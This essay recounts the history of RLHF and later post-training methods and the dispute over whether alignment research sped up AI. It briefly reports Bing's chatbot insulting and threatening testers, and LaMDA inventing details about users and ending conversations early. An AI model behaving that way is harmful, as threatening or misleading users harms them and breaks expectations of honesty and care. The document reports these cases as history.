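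Leike later divided the alignment tax into three kinds. One is a performance tax, a loss of ability that he proposed to measure by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the original model's performance, the tax is 100 percent. Another is a development tax, the cost of the alignment work in staff, contractors and computing. Leike guessed that InstructGPT's was between 5 and 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost. The final training runs took less than 2 percent of GPT-3's computing, so most of the cost was probably for people and experiments. He thought a model ten times larger or smaller would have needed about as much work.

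The third kind is a time-to-deployment tax, the delay between having a base model and a version aligned enough to release. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike later estimated it at about three because the team could reuse its code and data. He cautioned that the existing methods would stop working on sufficiently capable models, and speeding up the same process wouldn't help with those.

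A tax of 5 to 20 percent is easy to justify for a method that works. It is a bigger risk for a company that doesn't yet know whether the method will work, as OpenAI didn't when it started. By January 2022 the method had worked, and OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for all API customers, though they could still choose GPT-3. Leike said that reviewers and trial customers much preferred InstructGPT, according to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*. Ouyang and colleagues defended further alignment work on product grounds, writing that, at that time, spending more on aligning existing models would serve OpenAI's customers better than training larger ones.

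### WebGPT and ChatGPT

ChatGPT came from a neighboring project at OpenAI. In *WebGPT* (2021), Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and citing what it found. People demonstrated how to search, and others compared the answers. The best version generated many answers and returned the one that a reward model scored highest, without using reinforcement learning.

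The idea for WebGPT came from people who worked on alignment. *WebGPT* thanks Barnes and Christiano for suggesting the project, and Amodei for suggesting work on factual inaccuracy in language models. This suggests that Schulman's case for counting WebGPT as alignment research was not an excuse for a project he wanted to do anyway.

Schulman then led the creation of ChatGPT, according to his biography at Stanford HAI, an AI institute. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher from the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and RLHF, and the team left out its browsing, which was unreliable.

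OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free preview. OpenAI (2022) called it a "sibling model to InstructGPT" and said it could answer follow-up questions, challenge incorrect premises and reject inappropriate requests. InstructGPT had been weak at the last two. OpenAI said it released the model to get feedback from users and learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses.

The people who made ChatGPT didn't think they had invented much. Liam Fedus, who worked on it, said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it*, "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that OpenAI already had instruction-following models before ChatGPT. What was new to the public was a free chatbot that anyone could use. OpenAI didn't need alignment research to decide to offer one,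 but doing so would have been much less attractive if the model had answered a request with a list of similar requests.

In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter argued that Schulman's team would have built something equally good without the earlier work on RLHF. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning, and the commenter thought the success of GPT-3 would have drawn him to language models anyway. That seems plausible, since he had developed the algorithm that RLHF used. But he is a poor example of someone from outside the safety field, because he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and later went to Anthropic to work on aligning language models.

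### Anthropic's assistant

Former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. In the company's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues set out to train an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". They tried simple methods first, such as giving a base model a long prompt that showed a good assistant at work. Askell had contributed to InstructGPT before leaving OpenAI, and Ouyang and colleagues used a version of her three terms to judge the model.

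Askell and colleagues argued that capable language models had made it possible to work on alignment directly, so researchers now needed "a good excuse" not to. Ngo finds this absurd. OpenAI at least had a product that didn't do what users asked, but in his view Anthropic was inventing language agents to have something to align. The research did produce the forerunner of Claude, Anthropic's commercial chatbot. But "inventing" is too strong, because OpenAI's customers were already using plain GPT-3 for conversations, and OpenAI's sample prompts included one that introduced a helpful, clever and very friendly AI assistant.

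In April 2022 Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People chatted with a model and chose the better of two replies. Some asked for help with ordinary tasks, and others tried to provoke harmful replies. The company thus trained for harmlessness, which OpenAI had ranked below helpfulness when it trained InstructGPT. Anthropic found that RLHF improved the larger models' scores on most standard tests, which is a negative alignment tax in Leike's terms.

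Ngo argues that this work had ordinary motives, since making a model helpful is product development and making it "harmless" mostly meant avoiding offensive or politically awkward statements. Companies have commercial reasons to want both. But he credits Anthropic with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. A company that cared only about its product would have had good reason to release first, so this is some evidence that Anthropic's motives affected what it did, if not how it trained its models.

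In December 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced part of the human feedback with AI feedback, in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", about what makes a reply harmful. Training had two stages:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticizes its own answer in light of one of the principles, and rewrites it. The model then trains on the rewritten answers by supervised fine-tuning.
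2. The new model writes pairs of answers, and an AI model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, together with human comparisons about helpfulness, and reinforcement learning continues as usual.

Constitutional AI kept the reward model and reinforcement learning of RLHF but had an AI model, instead of people, make the comparisons about harm. This saved people from reading a great deal of unpleasant text. A company might want the change simply to save money. The method also resembles scalable oversight, because AI systems do some of the judging. But in recursive reward modeling the AI assistant helps a person reach a verdict, whereas in Constitutional AI the model gives the verdict itself. Ngo complains that RLHF was supposed to be a first step toward principled ways for people to check AI systems, and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of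 the checking to AI.

### Sparrow

DeepMind was slower to start working on language. Ngo recalls that around 2018 and 2019, the few people there who worked on it were training characters in game-like worlds to follow spoken or written instructions, in some cases with RLHF. Leike, Miljan Martic and Ngo did some of this in 2019. Another team spent a while building a virtual world called Gaia, where agents would hunt and eat each other.

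Irving's arrival from OpenAI changed this, according to passages from Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* that Ngo quotes. Irving knew that OpenAI had trained models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't say so, but he warned his new colleagues that they were falling behind. He also reproduced an argument he had written at OpenAI under the title "Language Is Enough". In 2020 he and Jack Rae started DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022).

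To support an answer with evidence, Sparrow writes a Google search query and reads part of a result before replying. For the "targeted" judgments, DeepMind broke good behavior into separate rules, such as not pretending to be human, and asked people to try to make Sparrow break a particular one. It trained one reward model on people's preferences between replies and another on whether a reply broke a rule. Judgments about rules give developers more information than a single preference, because a rater who only picks the better reply doesn't explain what was wrong with the other.

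Hassabis had expected Sparrow to fail because the method seemed too easy. His company, DeepMind, had built its reputation on reinforcement learning, so his doubts are good evidence that the idea wasn't obvious in advance. The team went ahead anyway, which is a reason not to read too much into what company leaders wanted. A safety researcher showed DeepMind's leaders how to make a product they had not asked for. Ngo considers Sparrow important for DeepMind's later model Gemini.

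### How independent were the three companies?

OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper in March 2022, Anthropic's RLHF paper followed in April, and DeepMind's paper on Sparrow came out in September. The timing resembles simultaneous discovery, which would be strong evidence that no particular group mattered if the three companies had been unconnected.

But the companies were closely connected. The 2017 paper on robots and Atari games had six authors. By 2022, Leike was leading alignment work at OpenAI, Amodei and Tom Brown were at Anthropic, and Shane Legg was at DeepMind. Christiano had contributed to InstructGPT, then left OpenAI to start the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, while Leike had moved the other way. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, also commented on drafts of OpenAI's WebGPT and InstructGPT papers.

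Anthropic's paper came out a month after OpenAI's, too soon for Anthropic to have copied it. The two teams worked in parallel, but they started from the same earlier research, some of which Anthropic's staff had done at OpenAI. DeepMind had contributed to the 2017 experiment, but it turned to language models largely because of Irving. The companies differed in the details. OpenAI used customers' prompts, Anthropic trained for harmlessness and then used AI feedback, and DeepMind wrote rules. Those choices were more independent than the decision to use RLHF.

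The three efforts therefore count as roughly one when asking where RLHF came from. This helps the defenders, because all three companies got the method from people connected to alignment research. It also weakens the common excuse alignment researchers gave for building chatbots, that someone else would do it anyway. Ngo points out that the most likely "someone else" was another group of alignment researchers. The three efforts can show that RLHF spread quickly among people who already knew about it, but not how long a company without any of those people would have taken.

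## Methods from outside the alignment teams, 2021 to 2026

Google's research division, then separate from DeepMind, is the closest example of a developer with a large language model and no alignment team deciding how to train it. By 2021 it had a 137-billion-parameter base model, not much smaller than GPT-3. Two groups there made this model more useful in different ways without using reinforcement learning.

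### Old datasets rewritten as instructions

GPT-3 did much better with worked examples in its prompt than without them. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, wanted to close that gap so that large models would be useful to more people. They used instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. To train their model, FLAN, they wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 existing datasets, turning a translation pair, for example, into a request to translate a sentence into French.

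"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general by sorting the datasets into 12 types of task and leaving every dataset of the tested type out of training. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. Models trained on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions did substantially worse. Instruction tuning improved performance on new types of task for the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer.

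Six weeks later BigScience, an open research collaboration, released a similar model called T0. BigScience wanted to test whether training on many explicit tasks could replace sheer size, and 36 people from 24 institutions contributed prompts. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets with about a sixteenth of its parameters. When the team gave GPT-3 ten phrasings of one reasoning test, it did little better than guessing on nine of them.

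The two groups worked at different institutions, with different base models and for different reasons, and they reached nearly the same method at nearly the same time. The three RLHF companies can't claim this kind of simultaneous discovery. OpenAI had given customers a supervised instruction-following model some months earlier, so neither group was first, but it is hard to believe that instruction tuning depended on any particular person.

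FLAN was still some way from being an assistant. Its instructions were typically a single sentence, and most of its tests had short answers that a program could grade. It beat its base model on only three of seven tests that already took the form of finishing a sentence. OpenAI's contractors later much preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model trained on FLAN's data. Instruction tuning taught a model to treat a prompt as a request, but the datasets contained little information about what people like in a long answer.

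### LaMDA's rated conversations

The other Google group did collect people's opinions. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, January 2022) described a chatbot of the same name, built from the same family of base models as FLAN. Paid workers talked to it about anything they liked. Other workers then marked each reply as sensible or not, specific or not, and interesting or not, and a separate group judged whether replies broke any of a list of safety rules.

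The researchers trained LaMDA to predict these ratings. When a user writes something, the model produces several candidate replies, discards those with a low predicted safety rating, and ranks the rest by

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose a user says "I love Eurovision". The reply "Me too" might get probabilities of 0.95, 0.1 and 0.1, for a score of 3.05. "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" might get 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for a score of 3.9, so the user sees the second reply. The researchers also used the same predictions to score 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, kept the best 800,000, and trained the model to imitate them.

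LaMDA therefore had the equivalent of a reward model, though not under that name. The best version of OpenAI's WebGPT also used a learned score to choose among several answers. Thoppilan and colleagues cite WebGPT, but it had appeared only a month earlier, and they trace their use of ratings to earlier chatbots. They write that their safety work "can be understood as a process for AI value alignment, at a high level". Their safety rules came from Google's published AI principles and dealt with present-day harms such as bias and bad advice.

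In one trial LaMDA played Mount Everest for an educational application, and raters found 65 percent of its messages helpful, against 18 percent for the base model. When the two models recommended music, the figures were 57 and 31 percent. But about 30 percent of the Everest version's replies contained factual claims that raters couldn't trace to a known source. LaMDA also sometimes promised to answer a question later, tried to end conversations early, or made up details about the user. Thoppilan and colleagues described LaMDA as a recipe for future products, not a finished product.

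By January 2022, Google had a model that followed instructions and a model that learned from ratings. Nobody there had publicly combined the two by asking people whether answers to every kind of request did what the user wanted, though this would have taken few additional resources. Google's raters were judging whether replies would catch someone's attention, which is a poor goal for an assistant, though a reasonable one for a conversation partner.

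### The models OpenAI's customers used in 2022

OpenAI tried a substitute for RLHF, and few people noticed. The InstructGPT models it made the default for customers in January 2022 were trained without reinforcement learning. OpenAI mentioned in a side note to the announcement that it had used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" training method. The forum post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* describes how its author spent months blaming RLHF for the odd habits of one of these models, text-davinci-002. The author discussed those habits with dozens of people, and none of them objected that the model hadn't been trained with RLHF.

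OpenAI later published an index of its training methods, which *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) restates. The company had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people and answers from its models that raters had scored 7 out of 7. It did use a reward model and reinforcement learning to train the successor, text-davinci-003, which came out on November 28, 2022, two days before ChatGPT.

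The data company Scale compared text-davinci-002 with the newer text-davinci-003 in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*. Each model sorted 250 restaurant and business reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was right 91.6 percent of the time and text-davinci-003 87.2 percent. Without examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30 percent more accurate than text-davinci-002, and about as accurate as text-davinci-002 had been with them. It could also write poems that rhymed, which text-davinci-002 mostly couldn't. When asked for a one-sentence summary, it averaged 42 words, against 23 for text-davinci-002. Scale had supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003, so it had an interest in a good result, but its findings were mixed and don't seem promotional.

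These differences look real but fairly modest, and they are the ones that matter for a product, because people don't usually give a chatbot four worked examples with a request. Some of the gap may not come from reinforcement learning, since OpenAI warned that it may have trained the models on different data. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found that the habit that started the discussion, giving the same confident answer repeatedly, was more common in text-davinci-002 than in text-davinci-003, which used the newer method.

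The comparison is weaker evidence about a world without RLHF than it seems. Leike said that the top-rated answers text-davinci-002 imitated came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few if any from base models. If some of those models were trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 was partly imitating its results. It also relied on the ratings that the alignment team had organized. So OpenAI could drop reinforcement learning with a modest loss of quality, but it still used human judgments.

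### What is known about Bing's chatbot

Microsoft opened a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, to testers in February 2023, and it soon insulted and threatened some of them. People who had found its internal name called it Sydney. An outside commentator guessed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and trained it only on sample conversations. The commentator based this guess on how differently it behaved from ChatGPT, and on a Microsoft presentation about its training that didn't seem to mention anything like RLHF. If the guess was right, Bing shows how a hurried substitute for RLHF behaved in public use.

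Even with later evidence, nobody outside the companies can say with confidence whether the chatbot's first public version had RLHF. On March 1, 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive in charge of the product, wrote that a new set of chat modes involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", so Microsoft was using RLHF by then. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot without more training, but not what kind of training it lacked. A New Yorker article of December 2023, with Microsoft executives among its sources, described workers comparing pairs of answers from Microsoft's version of GPT-4. The article called this RLHF, but it isn't clear whether the work came before or after the February release.

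Even a firm answer wouldn't isolate the effect of the training method. Bing ran on a newer model than ChatGPT did, and it read search results, which users could fill with text about the chatbot itself. Microsoft had also had time to prepare. Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI there, said OpenAI had shared the model in summer 2022, according to *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*. The same article notes that users in India had called Sydney rude in November 2022, much as later users did. Parakhin said the company had received no such complaints from its trial markets. A developer that misses complaints like these can release a bad chatbot whatever training method it uses.

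Bing is better evidence about demand for chatbots. Microsoft had been testing its Sydney chatbot in India since late 2021, at first on a language model of its own. A large company was therefore working on a chatbot a year before ChatGPT, and it didn't need an alignment argument to do so.

### A thousand examples or a million comparisons

In May 2023 researchers at Meta and three universities tested how little training an assistant needs. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Meta base model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. People judged that the resulting model, LIMA, answered at least as well as text-davinci-003 in 65 percent of cases and at least as well as GPT-4 in 43 percent. The paper, *LIMA* (2023), calls the first result striking because text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF, "a supposedly superior alignment method".

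Like many comparisons in this dispute, this one is flawed because the two models began from different base models. LIMA's dates from 2023, and Meta trained it on far more text than OpenAI used for GPT-3. LIMA's training also relied partly on human preferences, since more than half of its examples came from Stack Exchange and Reddit, where the researchers picked answers and stories that users had voted for. LIMA was weak on safety, where a company has most to lose. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

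Two months later, a product-minded team at the same company reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, recall that many of them initially preferred supervised fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning seemed obscure to people in their field. They stopped collecting example answers after 27,540, when they noticed that the model's answers were often as good as their annotators'. They put the effort into comparisons instead and collected more than a million.

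According to Touvron and colleagues, annotators differ a great deal in how well they write, so a model that imitates them learns from bad answers as well as good ones. The annotators agree much more about which of two answers is better. Touvron and colleagues credit RLHF with making their model write better than the annotators on some tasks. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same reason for the advantage of a reward model, which can recognize answers that are better than any in the examples.

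The two results are compatible. A thousand good examples can teach a strong base model to respond like an assistant, since it already has the knowledge. Comparisons then help it surpass the people who wrote the examples. This benefit grows as models get better, so an imitation-based substitute for RLHF would have looked nearly as good in 2022 and fallen further behind later.

Meta's reinforcement learning was also simpler than the name suggests. For the first four rounds, the Llama 2 team had the model write several answers, used the reward model to pick the best, and trained the model to imitate it. The team added PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used, only after those rounds. Like LaMDA and text-davinci-002, the early versions of Llama 2 got much of the benefit from selecting good answers. Each of these systems used a large collection of human judgments.

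Llama 2 can't show how soon Meta would have arrived at RLHF without the alignment researchers, because OpenAI's papers were widely known by 2023. But it does show that even after ChatGPT, many people on a capable team that hadn't yet tried RLHF would have chosen another method.

### Removing the reward model

Developers soon looked for ways to keep using comparisons without the trouble of reinforcement learning. *RRHF* (April 2023) scores each response by the probability the model assigns it, adjusted for length, and trains the model to rank several responses as people or a reward model would. It presents its procedure as similar to InstructGPT's three steps. A month later, Stanford researchers introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which became the best-known method of this kind.

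DPO looks like a different approach, because it has no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Its derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, begins with the RLHF objective that Ziegler and colleagues used for language, the average of r(x, y) − β ln (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π is the model in training and π₀ the starting model. The best possible model under it is

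π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that nothing does better, solve this formula for *r* and put the result into the objective, which becomes

β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* gives the maximum.

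Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it covers every text the model could write. RLHF gets around this by moving toward π\* through trial and error. DPO uses the formula in its solved form instead:

r(x, y) = β ln (π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

This expresses the reward through the probabilities of the best model. The next step is to put it into the formula for human preferences that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. If a person preferred response *a* to response *b*, the predicted probability of that choice is

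P = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

d = β ln (π\*(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − β ln (π\*(b|x) / π₀(b|x))

DPO replaces the unknown π\* with the model in training and adjusts that model to reduce −ln P over all the recorded choices. Every term in that expression is easy to compute.

At the start of training, the model is identical to π₀, so *d* is 0, P is one half and the loss is about 0.69. For P to reach 0.73, *d* has to reach 1. If β is 0.1, this means making *a* about 22,000 times as likely relative to *b* as it was at the start. In a response of 100 words, raising the probability of each word by about 10 percent is enough.

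DPO has the same objective as RLHF, and uses the same model of human choice, kind of data and penalty for drifting from the starting point. But it learns from a fixed set of responses, while reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones to judge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that DPO performs as well as existing RLHF algorithms or better, with almost no tuning. The paper leaves open how well a model trained this way handles unfamiliar prompts, and whether it can over-optimize as models trained against a reward model do.

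DPO is mixed evidence on replaceability. It starts from equations that the alignment teams had made standard, so it isn't an independent discovery. But a developer who had a large set of comparisons and had never heard of RLHF could have tried the obvious approach of making the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and DPO shows that a version of this works. The decision to collect the comparisons was the hard step to replace.

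### Rewards that need no human judge

The alignment teams contributed much less to the next large change, training on verifiable rewards. This method suits mathematics and programming, where checking the answer can replace both the raters and the reward model, and where sounding convincing doesn't raise an answer's score.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, supplied the best-known method for this. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, to make a model better at mathematics. PPO gets its prediction of how well the model will do from a second large network. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average score as the prediction:

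advantage of an answer = (its score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are right and score 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

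*DeepSeekMath* still took its scores from a learned reward model. In January 2025 DeepSeek used GRPO with simple checks on a much larger model. R1-Zero, a version trained without example answers, improved from 15.6 percent to 71 percent on a hard high-school mathematics competition, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the version it released to the public, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples before the reinforcement learning. It also added reward models that stood in for human preferences on general requests.

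DeepSeek, which had no evident interest in the alignment researchers' worries, developed a powerful form of reinforcement learning for language models but still wanted something like RLHF to make the result pleasant to use. Verifiable rewards can't do that alone, because no test can measure whether a poem is good. DeepSeek's work also wasn't fully separate from RLHF. GRPO modifies PPO and keeps a KL penalty toward a starting model, and OpenAI's team had used PPO with such a penalty on language models since 2019.

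Human preferences have since become a smaller part of training. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the InstructGPT recipe as standard in 2022 and 2023. In 2024, developers who published their methods typically used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then verifiable rewards, while companies that kept their methods private ran many stages of RLHF. DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning central to training in 2025. By June 2026, some developers were training many specialist models and using them to teach a single model. Lambert and Timbers think recipes changed more in the year before their survey than in the previous three.

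AI feedback has also replaced some of the human comparisons, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. The leading companies don't publish how many comparisons they still buy, so outsiders can't tell what share remains. Lambert's 2026 textbook still treats RLHF as one part of post-training.

### How long a substitute would have taken

If GPT-3 had existed and OpenAI had sold access to it, but nobody had applied RLHF to language models, an assistant that the public would use might have come as early as ChatGPT did, in November 2022, or up to about a year later. Instruction tuning had at least two independent inventors in 2021. By January 2022, Google had a chatbot trained on ratings, Microsoft was testing one in India, and OpenAI's customers were in effect complaining that its product didn't answer them. Any product team would have tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, and LIMA shows that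 this can work well with a strong base model.

An equivalent of RLHF, with one model trained on people's choices across every kind of request, would probably have taken longer. A reasonable estimate is one to three years after ChatGPT, or late 2023 to late 2025. The low end assumes that Google would have noticed how close LaMDA was to RLHF. Its researchers needed only to ask raters about helpfulness and train more directly on the predicted ratings, using an algorithm that had been public since 2017. Competition between chatbots would have given them a reason to make these changes.

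The high end of the range reflects how unattractive the idea looked. Hassabis expected it to fail, many of Meta's researchers preferred supervised fine-tuning even after seeing the idea succeed, and a team whose filter works well enough may not look for anything better. But a delay much longer than three years is hard to defend. Once developers were using reinforcement learning on mathematics, where answers can be checked, somebody would have wanted the same for writing, and a learned score is the natural replacement for a missing check. The range extends past two years because reinforcement learning on mathematics might have come later without RLHF's tools and experience.

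The first substitutes would have been usable but somewhat worse. Better examples or a filter based on ratings would have narrowed the gap that OpenAI found between InstructGPT and its supervised version. In ordinary use, the most noticeable loss would have been on unusual requests made without examples. It is harder to estimate how badly the substitutes would have behaved when provoked. LIMA failed on 4 of 10 malicious prompts, and Bing's chatbot, however it was trained, shows that a large company was willing to release a product with worse problems than that.

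These figures are based on GPT-3 arriving when it did. Without Amodei's push for larger models, which was partly motivated by alignment, large language models might also have come later. If so, the estimate should include that delay, and the effects of alignment research should include speeding up AI in general.

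## The dispute over credit and blame, 2022 to 2026

Many alignment researchers think that faster progress toward advanced AI is dangerous, because it leaves less time to make such systems safe. After ChatGPT, some of them asked whether RLHF had done more harm than good by helping to start a commercial boom. The answer, like claims of credit, depends partly on how long RLHF would have taken to appear if safety researchers hadn't developed it.

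### Christiano's defense

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in an essay of January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that developers would have adopted RLHF anyway, because they would want it more as models improved. He thought safety researchers had only sped up its adoption, and that doing so had mainly helped alignment research.

One benefit of building RLHF was that warnings about its failures became more persuasive. Earlier, a researcher who gave such warnings was describing a speculative flaw in a method nobody had built, while real models failed in much more mundane ways. RLHF also helped researchers choose what to work on. Christiano thought that much of the earlier alignment work addressed problems that RLHF solves, and that the field needed this work only if human judgments turned out to be too expensive to train on. He also wanted alignment researchers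 to get practice in making ideas work. Yudkowsky often dismissed proposals as too complicated for the real world, but Christiano thought some were not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters.

He thought RLHF research had sped up AI only slightly. Imitating good answers worked nearly as well, so RLHF did little for companies' revenue at the time. Safety researchers were also a small fraction of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. Withholding RLHF to slow AI down seemed to him like opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against new ones. Some critics worried that RLHF would hide a model's faults without fixing them. He answered that researchers could still study models trained without it, and that companies would otherwise hide the same faults with cruder methods.

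In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10. He guessed that he had sped up progress in that period by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The numbers are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days, but he called them wild guesses.

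Christiano accepted one possible objection as powerful. If training AI on human evaluations can't lead to safe advanced systems, RLHF was not a first step toward anything, and most of the benefits he listed aren't real.

### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, largely because it started a race between Google and Microsoft. He said he had spent two years telling people that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models.

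Habryka also doubted that anyone else would have developed RLHF soon. No lab without ties to the safety researchers had built its own version between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, a period he put at a year and a half. The gap was closer to two and a half years, which helps his argument. He overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, but it is a poor counterexample because Irving led the project.

Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with the public and made it easy to try, and most people hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He argued that they would have found out soon anyway, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4.

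Other readers disagreed about how much RLHF had improved the product. One thought a journalist or investor would have been just as impressed by a chatbot built with cruder methods. Another had found text-davinci-002, OpenAI's earlier model trained without reinforcement learning, unimpressive in small Turing tests, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better at conversation on the day it came out.

The most useful comment was that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF may produce good answers about equally often, but RLHF may do more to prevent terrible ones, which matter most to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. This is probably the best argument for Habryka's view, because Scale's comparison of OpenAI's models used ordinary tasks and would have missed such a difference. Habryka thought Bing's chatbot proved the point, since he believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and considered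 the result commercially unviable. Nobody outside the companies knows whether it had RLHF. A reader added that it repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA didn't, although neither of those had reinforcement learning, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

### Turning dollars into weeks

When Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, Habryka explained how he had checked it. He estimated total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including large companies' internal spending. He assumed that this total varies by about half from year to year, and that half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depends on how well AI products do. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of that amount, which seemed plausible to him for the most successful AI product so far.

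Another reader thought these totals were too high. If a company spends $300,000 on pay and $600,000 on equipment for each employee, a $50 billion budget would mean about 55,000 people working on AI. The reader guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion between them. With a smaller total, an extra $10 billion is harder to believe but would matter more if it were real.

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting, he accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2 to 5 percent. He guessed that this increase would bring advanced AI forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. Overall, he estimated that advanced AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

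Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the money ChatGPT attracted to speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly toward that goal. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. Even so, he didn't think the two estimates were enormously far apart. Apart from the lost time, he worried that AI would be harder to regulate with Microsoft and Google both committed to it.

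These estimates concern the release of ChatGPT, not RLHF alone. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks, or less if another company would soon have developed it. Christiano expected that a chatbot trained on good dialogues would have had nearly the same effect, so RLHF would account for only a small part of one to four weeks.

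OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have started the boom anyway, ChatGPT moved the boom forward by at most about 15 weeks. It probably brought advanced AI forward by less than that, because progress also depends on building chip factories and training researchers, not just on investment. Habryka's higher figures can therefore be right only if GPT-4 would have made much less of an impression without ChatGPT before it. That is possible, because OpenAI might have sold GPT-4 only to software developers, as it had GPT-3.

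### Ngo's criticism

Ngo's *What just happened?* (August 2026) focuses more on whether people can trust alignment researchers than on how many weeks the field lost. Ngo says he can't reliably judge whether accelerating AI was bad for the world, and he doesn't think others can either. Alignment researchers had said they would advance alignment faster than capabilities, but he argues that they then helped three leading companies build more capable AI while finding reasons to approve of it. He calls this tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization".

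Ngo's main argument from RLHF is that a far-sighted team interested only in capabilities would have written much the same papers. He adds that little of the promised follow-up work happened. Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified RLHF as preparation for scalable oversight, but Ngo knows of only two attempts at more principled research on it at OpenAI, and neither got far.

Christiano had already given part of the explanation in 2023. He had expected debate and related methods to start producing interesting results with models about the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but his estimate was too low by a factor of about 100. He thought the most compelling argument against the value of his work followed from this error: alignment researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent those years on methods that work with smaller models. This is a serious concession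 because he had wanted RLHF early to start on the methods that would follow it, and the models weren't ready for them.

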